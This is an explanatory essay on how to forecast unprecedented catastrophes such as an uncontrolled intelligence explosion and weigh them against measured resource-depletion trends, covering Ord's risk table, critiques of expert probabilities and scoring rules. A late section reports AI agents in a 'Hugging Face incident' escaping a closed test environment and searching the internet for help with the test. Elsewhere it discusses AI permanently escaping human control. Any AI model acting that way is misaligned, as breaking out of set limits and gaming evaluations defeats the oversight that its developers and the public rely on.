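# Forecasting catastrophes that have never happened and weighing them against measured resource trends

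## What is being compared, and why the comparison is disputed

An unprecedented catastrophe kills a large share of humanity or does comparable lasting damage, and is of a kind or size that nobody has recorded. An intelligence explosion that escapes human control would be one. Forecasting such a catastrophe means estimating its likelihood without any past cases. For resource depletion, companies and statistical agencies measure the stock, use, price and quality of oil, metals and water every year. Each of these series is a resource trend, and continuing one at its recent rate is called trend extrapolation. But the series describe inputs, and the collapse that some writers expect to follow from depletion may have no more precedent than an intelligence explosion. Much of the argument over whether the two risks can be compared is about this point.

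### The exchange of 2010

On 21 May 2010, Stuart Staniford, a computer scientist who wrote about oil supply, ranked four problems in his essay *Singularity > Climate Change > Peak Oil > Financial Crisis* (archived on the website Resilience). He used ">" to mean that the problem on the left would have its main impact later and was a more serious threat to humanity. Peak oil is the point at which world oil output reaches its maximum and starts to fall. The singularity, as Staniford used the term, is machine intelligence that overtakes human intelligence and keeps speeding up technical progress.

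He did not rank the four threats by the quality of their data. Financial crises had the longest record, but he put them last, partly because that record showed societies living through centuries of defaults and partly because debt is not a physical quantity. Oil ranked third because it is a physical quantity and replacing the infrastructure that burns it would take decades. But he thought rich societies wasted enough oil that fuel prices could push them to use it a few percent more efficiently each year, as they had around 1980. Climate change ranked higher because there is no similar price signal until decades of damage are unavoidable. He put the singularity first because more innovation was unlikely to solve a problem that innovation was causing. His concern was that machines would leave most people with no part in the economy. To illustrate this, he extended the falling share of American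 men aged 25 to 54 in work out to 2100, though he was not very confident in the curve. One of his readers would have put climate change first because it was certain and bad, while the singularity might never happen and might do good if it did.

The comparison came up again a month later in *Open Thread June 2010 Part 3* (2010) on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI. A commenter noted that the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with AI risk, had concentrated on an "unfriendly" intelligence explosion, driven by AI that does not share human values. The commenter was not sure this was a greater risk than world war or a shortage of natural resources. Someone replied that a resource shortage could hardly cause extinction, and that unfriendly AI was the one unavoidable risk, because humanity might get past the others by luck but would have to solve this one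 in any case. Elsewhere in the thread, a participant said the explosion was not imminent but was certain to come eventually, unless civilization ended first.

The doubter answered that extinction was too narrow a test, because a society that ran out of a source of electricity before finding a substitute might fall back to preindustrial life and stay there. In the argument that followed, one person said that scarcity raises prices and buyers switch to something else, and that neither sunlight nor decaying isotopes would run out within a thousand years. An opponent agreed that substitutes existed but said the outcome depended on whether oil would keep yielding enough energy, beyond what was used to extract it, to both feed people and build the replacements. This participant expected a large gap in supply between 2015 and 2060.

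The participants disagreed about how bad an outcome had to be to count and about what a decline in oil would lead to, but hardly at all about measurements. They also ranked different AI risks, since Staniford meant mass unemployment and the LessWrong commenters meant the loss of human control.

### What an intelligence explosion is

The term comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that one could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*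 (1993), Vinge quotes Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, and he did not regard the intelligence explosion as a catastrophe in itself. He also thought it more likely than not that such a machine would be built in the twentieth century (quoted on organism.earth), but none was. This error counts against his sense of timing but does not affect his argument about machine design.

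The philosopher David Chalmers set out that argument in explicit steps in *The Singularity* (2010). His version has three premises: there will be AI of at least human level; it will soon lead to AI more intelligent than any human; and that will soon lead to AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", by which Chalmers means anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster or a decision not to proceed. A collapse caused by resource depletion would be a defeater, so a high probability of early collapse lowers the probability of an intelligence explosion later in the century.

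The argument's conclusion is that superintelligence will exist, which leaves open whether that would be good. Chalmers lists an end to disease and poverty among the possible benefits and an end to the human race among the dangers. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) likewise distinguish a controlled intelligence explosion from an uncontrolled one and ask how to make the first more likely. The Singularity Institute, the organisation that the LessWrong commenter doubted, said that it did not know when an explosion would occur and did not see predicting the outcome as its job. It reasoned that trying to intervene would be pointless if the outcome were already fixed.

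Chalmers also notes that people use the word "singularity" in different ways. The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses it for accelerating technical change in general, Vinge for a point beyond which prediction fails, and Good's successors for the intelligence explosion itself. Staniford took his version from Kurzweil.

A recent definition is easier to check against events. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has 22 authors, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief scientist of OpenAI. The research institute GovAI's summary of the paper describes the event as the compression of years of AI progress into months or less, which an observer could in principle see happen. The long-run sense, a self-sustaining acceleration in which AI systems improve AI systems, stays close to Good's.

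### Probabilities and quantities

The dispute involves two meanings of "probability". A frequency measures how often something has happened. If a river gauge recorded four floods in a hundred years, the frequency is 4% a year. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. Frequencies often inform credences, and someone who knows the flood record will usually adopt 4% as their credence in a flood next year. But a person can also have a credence where no frequency exists. Chalmers, for example, wrote in 2010 that his credence in human-level AI before 2100 was somewhere over one-half, a figure he could not have reached by counting past cases.

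To get a frequency for a new case, a forecaster has to decide which past cases resemble it. Those cases form the reference class. A world oil peak, for example, might be grouped with earlier oil peaks in single countries or with past shortages of any fuel. The base rate is how often the event being forecast occurred within the class. If three of twenty past fuel shortages had ended in famine (invented numbers), the base rate of famine would be 15%. A different class could give a different rate, and the difficulty of choosing between classes is called the reference class problem.

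A resource stock is the amount that exists at one moment, such as the oil in a field. A flow is an amount per unit of time, such as the barrels extracted from that field each day. Peak oil is a claim about the flow of oil production, which can fall while a great deal of oil remains underground.

A resource is all of a material that geologists think exists in usable form, and a reserve is the part that someone can extract profitably with present technology. Reserves can grow even when the resource does not. For example, miners largely ignored one class of zinc ores until new chemical processing turned them into large, cheap reserves. Dividing reserves by yearly use therefore does not give the date when a material will run out, because prices and technology keep changing the size of the reserves.

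### Three senses of "no precedent"

People say that a catastrophe has no precedent when they mean quite different things.

- Nothing of the kind has occurred. No AI system is known to have set off a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress, so there is no base rate for what follows one.
- It has occurred, but only on a smaller scale. Single wells, fields and regions have passed their peak of oil output, while the world as a whole has far less experience to draw on.
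- It occurred before anyone kept records. Large asteroid impacts left craters and layers of rock, from which geologists can estimate a rate even though nobody wrote down what happened.

Staniford called peak oil unprecedented, remarking in the Resilience essay that nobody had written papers about the many earlier oil peaks. World production had never peaked before, but production in individual oil regions had, so whether the event has a precedent depends on how one describes it. The same holds for AI. There are plenty of recent cases of AI systems doing part of the work of AI research, but none of AI systems speeding up their own improvement until humans cannot keep pace. Somebody who wants a base rate will tend to choose the broader description, but the cases it covers resemble the feared event less.

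A lack of precedent also does not show that a danger is imaginary. A LessWrong commenter in the June thread argued that if the singularity were so momentous, mainstream opinion would surely be discussing it. Another replied that only physicists had seriously discussed nuclear war for decades after the idea of the bomb first appeared. The example shows that public silence is weak evidence against a risk, but it does not help estimate the size of one, since physicists and others have also discussed many things that never happened.

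### One chain for both risks

Both fears, taken apart, have the same four links. Somebody measures an input. The input carries the system past a threshold, where the process changes character. A catastrophe follows. Then humanity fails to recover. Given the measured input, the probability of a lasting catastrophe by this route is a product:

P(threshold) × P(catastrophe, given the threshold) × P(no recovery, given the catastrophe)

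| Link | Intelligence explosion | Resource depletion |
|---|---|---|
| Measured input | Share of AI research that AI systems carry out; a short series from the companies themselves | Output, price, reserves and ore grade; long series for many materials |
| Threshold | AI progress sustains its own acceleration; preliminary evidence | Supply falls faster than users can save or substitute; partial evidence from regional declines and price shocks |
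| Catastrophe | AI systems escape human control and cause mass death or comparable damage; no case | Shortage brings down the world economy and kills on a large scale; no case |
| Failure to recover | Humans never regain control; no case | Industrial society never returns; no case |

The top row has changed since 2010. Staniford then had chip speeds and employment figures, neither of which measured how much AI contributed to improving AI. According to GovAI, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. This is one company's account of its own work over less than half a year, and it is limited evidence compared with the record for oil. But it is a measured trend, so it is wrong to treat depletion as the only measured risk of the two.

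The evidence on both sides is weaker at the threshold. GovAI describes the evidence as preliminary that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that resist automation. Those obstacles, or a shortage of computing hardware, could also slow or prevent an intelligence explosion, according to InfoCom's Greek account of the paper, *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). The oil data are better but still ambiguous, and a high point can be identified as the peak only in hindsight. In 2010 Staniford already expected output to exceed its 2008 high, and a reader pointed out that revised official figures put crude production higher in 2005 than in 2008.

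Neither risk has a measured link beyond the threshold. In *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*, the Korean journalist 정 (2026) reports the paper's warning that powerful AI systems could permanently escape human control, which in the most extreme case could end in human extinction. For depletion, one LessWrong participant cited Easter Island as proof that markets cannot always overcome a shortage, but it is at best a small and distant case. Staniford accepted the first two links for oil but rejected the third. He thought a peak before about 2030 was almost certain, but that it would not be a mortal threat unless people seriously mishandled it.

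The fourth link, failure to recover, explains part of the LessWrong disagreement. Extinction rules out recovery, so anyone who counts only extinctions doesn't need to estimate that link separately. The doubter's case about electricity depended almost entirely on that link, because a permanent return to preindustrial life would count as a catastrophe even if few people died.

Good data on the input do little to narrow the final answer. Suppose, for illustration, that long measurement lets everyone agree on a probability of 0.5 for passing the threshold, while informed people put the probability of each of the two later links anywhere between 0.01 and 0.5. The product then ranges from 0.00005 to 0.125, a factor of 2,500. More years of oil or AI statistics will not narrow that range unless they also provide evidence about the later links.

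### Four views

One response is that a probability is a degree of belief, that people can form one about any event, and that every risk can therefore be placed in a single ranking. Opponents hold that a number with no record behind it differs in kind from a frequency, and that a list mixing the two misleads its users. Some take a middle position, counting speculative estimates as evidence but discounting them more heavily the less support they have. Other writers, in a line that includes the 1972 study *The Limits to Growth*, regard resource depletion as the better-founded warning, because its inputs are on record and material growth cannot continue forever on a finite stock.

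## The view that every risk can be given a probability and ranked

Governments and foundations have limited money to divide among dangers, so some people want every risk in one ranking. Suppose a foundation must spend its last £1 million on either research on controlling AI or a project to secure mineral supplies. It chooses the minerals project and declines to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe because nobody has any data. On this view, the foundation has still judged the probability, because it acted as though it were too low to justify choosing the AI research.

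One can work out roughly what figure the choice implies. Assume that the foundation wants to prevent as much expected loss as it can, which is one decision rule among several. The value of spending the money on a given risk is then

p × r × L

where p is the probability of the catastrophe, r is the fraction of that probability that the money would remove, and L is the size of the loss. Say the foundation puts a catastrophe from mineral depletion at 1 in 1,000 and thinks it would be as bad as one caused by AI. If the money would cut either risk by the same fraction, choosing minerals makes sense only if the AI catastrophe has a probability of 1 in 1,000 or less. If the money would cut the AI risk by only a tenth as large a fraction, the limit rises to 1 in 100.

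A budget therefore does imply weights, but each weight combines probability, preventability and harm, so an outsider who sees only the spending cannot tell whether the foundation thinks AI catastrophe unlikely, impossible to prevent or less harmful. A committee that reached its split by bargaining may have no shared belief. People who hold the view see this as another reason to state the probability, because otherwise nobody can check which of the three factors decided the spending. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) make the practical case that researchers need quantities to set priorities and to judge technologies that lower one risk while raising another.

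The argument is weaker where options do not compete. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute wrote a reply to Beard and his co-authors. In the institute's summary of that reply, *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020), he notes that an action which reduces a risk and has no downside is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. He adds that people often make important decisions about these risks without any figures, and that they tend to learn more from the analysis behind a number than from the number.

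### Credences without a record

Even when a person has no frequency to base them on, their credences have to be coherent, meaning that together they obey the rules of probability. Otherwise, a bookmaker could sell that person a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

One of these rules is that today's credence must equal the average of the credences one might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. A sceptic might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day at 1%. She says that such an attack would raise her estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. But a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand contributes one in 100,000 to the average, which is ten times her present estimate. She must either start higher or move no further than one in 10,000 after an attack. A worried colleague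 might start at 10%, think the attack 80% likely and move only to 10.2% if it came. His estimates are coherent as long as he drops to 9.2% if it never comes.

Neither of these two people has a base rate for AI catastrophe, yet both have said how they will revise their estimates in response to events. A person can hold either starting credence consistently, so coherence is no reason to prefer one over the other. In most sciences this hardly matters, because people who start far apart come to agree as evidence accumulates. Beard and colleagues point out that evidence about existential risk is so sparse that the starting credence keeps a disproportionate influence on the result.

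### Disagreement and accountability

Defenders of explicit probabilities also object that the usual alternative, a word such as "unlikely," means different things to different people. The intelligence analyst Richards Heuer reported that 23 NATO officers varied widely in how they interpreted common expressions of likelihood. Two officials who both call an AI catastrophe "unlikely" may mean one in ten and one in 10,000, and they could argue about policy at length without noticing that they disagree about the odds. Stating numbers would make that disagreement visible, so people could look for its source. A follow-up study to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise on such dangers, traced much of the disagreement about AI to differences in the participants' general view of the world.

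Published probabilities can also be checked against later events. On 15 December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' estimates, put the chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023 at 34%. Their estimate had reached 45% by 28 January 2022. On 9 February, Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The Metaculus estimate rose to 70% overnight on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. One invasion cannot show whether 34% was a good estimate in December, but with hundreds of questions, forecasters can check whether events given a 34% chance happen about a third of the time.

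Nobody can check forecasts of extinction against a record of past outcomes. Metaculus has a question about extinction, but it asks people to answer in good faith because no forecaster could collect a reward for being right. The usual response is to hold forecasters accountable indirectly, by scoring them on nearer questions. The argument is that someone who is repeatedly surprised by AI progress deserves less trust about where it will lead. That seems reasonable, but Beard and colleagues found no obvious way to tell how success on short-term questions relates to success on long-term ones.

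### Ord's table

*The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, contains the most complete ranking of this kind by one person. Ord gives the probability that each source of danger will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, through extinction, a collapse with no recovery or a permanent dystopia. A famine that killed a third of humanity would be unprecedented, but it would not count in Ord's table if the survivors rebuilt.

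Ord puts the chance that unaligned AI, roughly AI whose aims conflict with human values, ends humanity's prospects at 1 in 10. He gives 1 in 30 each for engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers, 1 in 1,000 each for climate change and nuclear war, and 1 in a million for asteroids and comets. His total is 1 in 6. Resource depletion falls under "other environmental damage", at 1 in 1,000, a category that Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020) describes as covering overpopulation, running out of critical resources and loss of biodiversity. Ord's figure for depletion alone can be no higher than that, so he rates AI as at least a hundred times more likely to end humanity's prospects.

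Ord explained where the numbers came from in an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). The asteroid figure is based on the most measurement. Astronomers think they have found all four asteroids more than 10 kilometres across in orbits near the Earth. They estimate that there are about 920 between 1 and 10 kilometres across, of which they have found 95%, and they infer the number still undiscovered from the falling rate of new discoveries. The chance that one of the largest hits the Earth is about one in 1.5 million in an average century, but at most about a hundredth of that in the next century, because none of the orbits astronomers have plotted leads to a collision.

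Ord's one in a million is much higher than that last figure. Part of the difference presumably comes from smaller asteroids and from comets, which are faster and harder to spot. The rest comes from judgements about what would follow an impact, such as whether people could stockpile enough food to survive. So even the estimate for the best-measured risk in the table relies on subjective judgement as well as measurement.

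Ord's 10% estimate for AI is the product of two subjective probabilities. He put the chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century at 50%, which he said was in line with surveys of AI experts and of the public. He put the chance that humanity then fails to stay in charge of its future at 20%, on the grounds that the researchers trying to align AI with human values find the work extremely difficult and are not very hopeful. He built the nuclear figure the same way, from a 5% chance of full-scale war and a 2% chance that such a war would end humanity's potential.

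He said that writing a whole book about these dangers without giving numbers would have been almost irresponsible. He kept the table separate from the book's scientific figures, and did not claim that readers of his account of each risk would have to accept his number.

The table is awkward for setting budgets because the 1 in 6 already allows for people recognising the dangers and acting on them. If the world mostly ignored them, Ord's estimate would be about 1 in 3. A government that did nothing because it judged 1 in 6 tolerable would be relying on a figure that already factors in efforts to reduce the risk. Ord preferred the lower figure because a probability normally means one's best guess about what will happen, and because "business as usual" is hard to define.

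#### How precise the figures are

In the caption Ord warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. Aird found that margin surprisingly narrow and suggested, half in jest, that some of the numbers might be out by a factor of 10 to 50. A commenter on Aird's post pointed out that the factor of three probably comes from rounding. Ord rounded many entries to the nearest power of ten, which can put a number out by up to the square root of ten, about 3.2. If so, Ord is in effect claiming that his powers of ten are right, which is what is in doubt for AI. The possible error is also lopsided, since an estimate of 1 in 10 could be a hundred times too high but no more than ten times too low.

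Aird (2020) assembled a database of other people's risk estimates. It includes median answers from a survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, estimates from a 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong for the Global Challenges Foundation, and figures James Fodor published in 2020 in reply to Ord. All three sets cover roughly the next century.

| Danger | Ord | 2008 survey | Pamlin and Armstrong | Fodor |
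|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 5% | 0–10% | 0.05% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3% | 2% | 0.0001% | 0.0002% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 1% | 0.005% | none |
| Climate change | 0.1% | none | 0.01% | none |
| Environmental damage other than climate | 0.1% | none | 0.5% | none |
| Asteroids | 0.0001% | none | 0.00013% | none |

The columns measure slightly different things. The survey asked only about extinction, Pamlin and Armstrong also counted collapse without recovery, and Fodor considered a single route to an AI catastrophe. Fodor also said that his estimates should not be taken very seriously and that he gave them mainly to show how far he disagreed with Ord. Even so, the estimates are clearly much closer for asteroids than for AI or engineered pandemics. The two asteroid figures differ by less than a third, while Ord's estimate for AI is 200 times Fodor's and the estimates for engineered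 pandemics differ by a factor of about 30,000.

Even the order of AI and environmental risk is uncertain. Ord puts the risk from AI a hundred times higher than the environmental risk, but Pamlin and Armstrong give a range of zero to 10% for AI and 0.5% for ecological catastrophe, so their estimates do not show which is more likely. Aird warns that many of the estimators had read each other's numbers or talked to each other at length, so agreement between their estimates would not settle the order. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who estimated the harm from failing to align AI at about 10%, said he would give different numbers if asked again.

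#### Ord's later revisions

Ord returned to the table in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He repeated the original probabilities for climate, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI and gave no new ones, but he said which way each risk had moved. He said climate risk had fallen, partly because emissions were no longer heading for the worst of the standard scenarios. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' scientific body, had also narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which made extreme outcomes less probable. He said nuclear risk had risen, citing the invasion of Ukraine, the expiry in two years' time of the last arms control treaty between the United States and Russia, and a collapse in funding for work on arms reduction.

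He called the picture for AI mixed. Language models had overtaken game-playing systems as the leading kind of AI. They are not inherently agents pursuing a goal, and they have absorbed a great deal of text about human values. But the largest technology companies had begun to race each other. He saw it as an improvement that governments had started to pay attention.

The talk shows how someone can update credences without frequencies, and the climate revision in particular rests on measured quantities. It also shows how rounding can hide changes. Ord explained that he had mostly rounded the figures to the nearest factor of ten and that none had changed by that much. A risk could therefore double without changing the table, and a reader who wanted to hold him to account for his view of AI between 2020 and 2024 would have only the word "mixed" to go on. The Generalist still gave his total as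 roughly one in six when it introduced a later podcast interview with him.

### How the numbers are made

One worry about a single ranking is that it puts good and bad estimates side by side. Beard and colleagues examined the methods behind 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of existential hazard. They grouped the methods into ten types and rated each on four criteria: how well it uses the little evidence there is (rigour), how well it handles uncertainty, how easily a small research group can apply it (accessibility), and how much it helps with policy and communication (utility).

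| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large existing models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
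| Surveys of opinion | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Opinions weighted by past accuracy or similar | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured expert discussion | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

A toy model is a very simple calculation from historical data, such as multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it escapes and spreads. A fault tree starts from a disaster and works backwards through its possible causes, joining them with "and" and "or". The analyst multiplies probabilities at each "and", which is correct only if the causes are independent. Two independent safeguards that each fail 1% of the time will both fail 1 time in 10,000, but they will fail together more often if a single power cut would disable both. A Bayesian network can handle that case because the analyst enters how likely each failure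 is given the others, but it needs many more numbers, which the analyst has to guess where evidence is thin.

Estimates of the risk from AI are hard to rank alongside those for other hazards because they rely more on opinion. Researchers had applied the highest-rated method, adapting large existing models, to pandemics, climate change and asteroids. Every source on AI relied at least partly on opinion, compared with 45% of sources overall. Ord's table came out too late for the review, but his 10% for AI is his own opinion divided into two steps, and the review gave individual opinion the lowest possible rating for handling uncertainty.

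Past data do not guarantee a good estimate either. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the chance that research on modified influenza viruses would start a global pandemic. Both came from the same toy model, yet they differed by a factor of more than ten million. This suggests that estimates from data can depend on judgement as heavily as estimates from opinion do, which helps the case for a common scale but gives no reason to trust the opinions more.

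Pooling experts' opinions by taking medians can give inconsistent results even when each expert is consistent. For example, three hypothetical experts might put the chance of superintelligent AI at 90%, 50% and 10%, and the chance that it would then cause extinction at 10%, 50% and 90%, respectively. The median answers are 50% and 50%, which multiply to 25%. But multiplying each expert's own two answers gives 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%. A survey could report either 25% or 9% as the group's view.

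Above all, Beard and his co-authors want researchers to use structured discussion more. In the Delphi technique, which the research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again, for two or more rounds. Conversation can also draw out estimates that experts at first refuse to give. When David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural outbreak that kills a billion people, they disputed that it could happen. He asked them for a fundamental reason why not, and then what properties such a disease would need. Only one still called it impossible, now arguing that public health measures would always stop it in time. None of the specialists would let him quote them by name.

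In his reply, Baum separated the chance that an event such as a nuclear war occurs from the chance that it is then severe enough to pass the threshold for an existential catastrophe. The second chance depends on how well survivors cope, so it requires a different kind of study. It also depends on where the threshold is set. Beard and his co-authors set it at the collapse of civilization, while others set it at extinction. That choice affects where depletion ranks, as it did in the LessWrong argument over oil.

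GCRI also reports Baum's observation that, of the ten methods, the ones that give better results are harder to use. Quick estimates are therefore tempting, and their flaws are easy to overlook. In *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard and his co-authors accepted this trade-off but replied that the field could easily improve on both quality and ease of use. For example, according to their original review, a few hours of training can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are, yet few of those who had published estimates said they had taken any.

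A ranking could also show how good each estimate is. The IPCC does this with two scales, one for the likelihood of a finding and one for confidence in it, based on the evidence and the agreement among experts. Under such a scheme, an asteroid impact might be "very unlikely, high confidence" and an AI catastrophe "unlikely, low confidence". This would partly answer the complaint about mixing estimates, but it leaves open how much low confidence should count against a risk when money is short.

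### Official rankings

Most public bodies that compare unlike risks have not produced a table like Ord's. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), written for the US Department of Homeland Security to meet a 2022 law, covers six hazards: asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, nuclear conflict and AI. It does not cover resource depletion, so it does not compare depletion with AI.

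The 2025 edition of the British government's *National Risk Register* comes closer to a common scale. Departments and outside experts describe a reasonable worst case for each risk and score its likelihood and impact from one to five. Each likelihood score stands for a band of probability, and the lowest band covers everything under 0.2% within the assessment period. These bands suit floods and power failures but cannot separate the risks at issue here, because a danger with odds of one in a thousand gets the same score as one with odds of one in a million. The register's matrix of scores is also only for sudden events, such as a failure of the gas or water supply. The government assesses slower dangers, in which it includes AI, separately as chronic risks.

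The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* ranks AI and resource shortages in the same list. The Forum asks people in business, government, universities and civil society to score the severity of each risk over two years and over ten, then orders the risks by average score. But respondents never state a probability. One person might give "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" a high score because she expects widespread job losses, and another because he sees a small chance of extinction. Someone else might score "natural resource shortages" just as high because shortages have already begun where he lives. The averages show how worried the respondents are, and a risk can rank high without anyone having estimated how likely it is.

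## The view that risks without a record should not be ranked beside measured ones

Someone can accept that people hold credences about everything and still object to a table that puts those credences next to measured risks. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made that objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They object to using forecasts of AI extinction to set public policy, but not to researchers making such forecasts as an academic exercise or companies using them in their own decisions. Under their argument, a private foundation could consult Ord's table when choosing between AI research and mineral supplies, but a government could not cite it as grounds for restricting AI.

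### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster who puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 10% can justify that estimate to a sceptic in only three ways: induction, deduction or personal judgement.

Induction means estimating how likely an event is from how often similar events have happened. Car insurers do this with the accident records of similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice of which drivers count as similar might shift an estimate by about 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Political events leave more room for choice. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, noted that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. To estimate the risk of human extinction from AI, people have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal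 species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these comparisons helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether developers will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it.

Deduction means working out a probability from a theory. A poker player who has seen five cards, four of them hearts, knows that nine of the 47 unseen cards are hearts, and can calculate the odds of drawing one without a record of past games. For AI, some forecasters have assumed that a human-level machine needs about as much computation as a human brain, and then made assumptions about how much the brain uses. Narayanan and Kapoor call this tenuous. Even if the assumptions were correct, they would only help predict when such a machine could be built, not whether people could control it.

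That leaves judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not accept as an independent basis for a forecast. They argue that an intuition must come from past cases or some understanding of the mechanism, even if the forecaster cannot put it into words. Without relevant cases or a theory, calling the number a judgement only hides the fact that nothing supports it. They point to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where estimates of AI extinction differed by a factor of 100 or more and hardly any of the written reasons included a quantitative model. One speculation was that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

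Narayanan and Kapoor exempt asteroids, although nobody has recorded an impact that came close to ending humanity. Scientists can estimate the frequency of large impacts from thousands of small ones, and can calculate how large an impact would ruin world agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor say that this works only because the system is purely physical, whereas the unknowns for AI concern technical progress and governance. So an unprecedented catastrophe qualifies if a reliable theory connects it to smaller cases that people have observed.

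Some smaller incidents involving AI have now occurred. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All* (2026), Mounk describes how AI agents in the Hugging Face incident escaped a closed test environment and searched the internet for help with the test. Such incidents are evidence about whether AI systems stay within the limits people set, and forecasters had less of this evidence in 2024. But astronomers have a law relating the frequency of small asteroids to that of large ones, and nobody has one for AI escapes, so these incidents can change a forecaster's estimate of the risk but can't establish a specific probability.

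### Justifying costs to the people who bear them

The essay's other main argument is about legitimacy. A tipster who gives odds on the Kentucky Derby does not have to explain them, because people can ignore them. But a government that bans the release of open AI models, which anyone can download and modify, restricts the companies and individuals who would have used them. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it a core principle of liberal democracy that the state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who acts on a probability must therefore be able to explain it to the public, which is possible only if the forecaster has explained it.

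People often repeat these figures without the reasons behind them. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) recounts how Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, and how Geoffrey Hinton then told a television interviewer that this was "not unreasonable". The article complains that hardly anyone asked where the figure came from. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found that such calculations were widespread there too. They argue that the numbers give speculation an air of objectivity. That may well explain why people believe the figures, but it does not show that the figures are wrong.

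Explicit probabilities do not always remove ambiguity either, though their defenders hope they will. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

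The legitimacy argument puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, so the essay lists reasons why estimates might be too high. For example, people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote reasons why estimates might be too low, but they find those less persuasive and set them aside because the people calling for restrictions rely on high estimates.

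This leaves out some of the people affected. If AI does carry a serious risk of catastrophe, its developers are imposing that risk on everyone exposed to it without having justified it to them. One could reply that coercion by the state needs more justification than a danger created by private companies, which is a further moral claim unrelated to the quality of forecasts. A commenter on the essay objected that if many national security experts put the chance of Russia using nuclear weapons in the coming year at around 5%, no sensible minister would ignore them just because the figure lacked a reference class. The legitimacy argument is consistent with this case as long as the minister responds with something that takes away nobody's freedom, such as civil defence or diplomacy.

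### Why a track record does not settle the matter

A forecaster who cannot explain a number might still ask to be trusted because of past results. Forecasting organisations measure those results with scoring rules. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Scores closer to zero are better, and the same forecast scores −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it does not.

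The Brier and logarithmic scores both penalize overestimates of rare events very lightly. Suppose an event has a one-in-a-million chance and a forecaster gives it 1%. The event almost certainly won't happen, and the penalty will then be 0.0001 on the Brier score or 0.01 on the logarithmic score. The penalty for a single 70% forecast varies by 0.40 or 0.85, respectively, depending on whether the event happens. That difference equals the penalty for about 4,000 such overestimates on the Brier score, or 85 on the logarithmic score.

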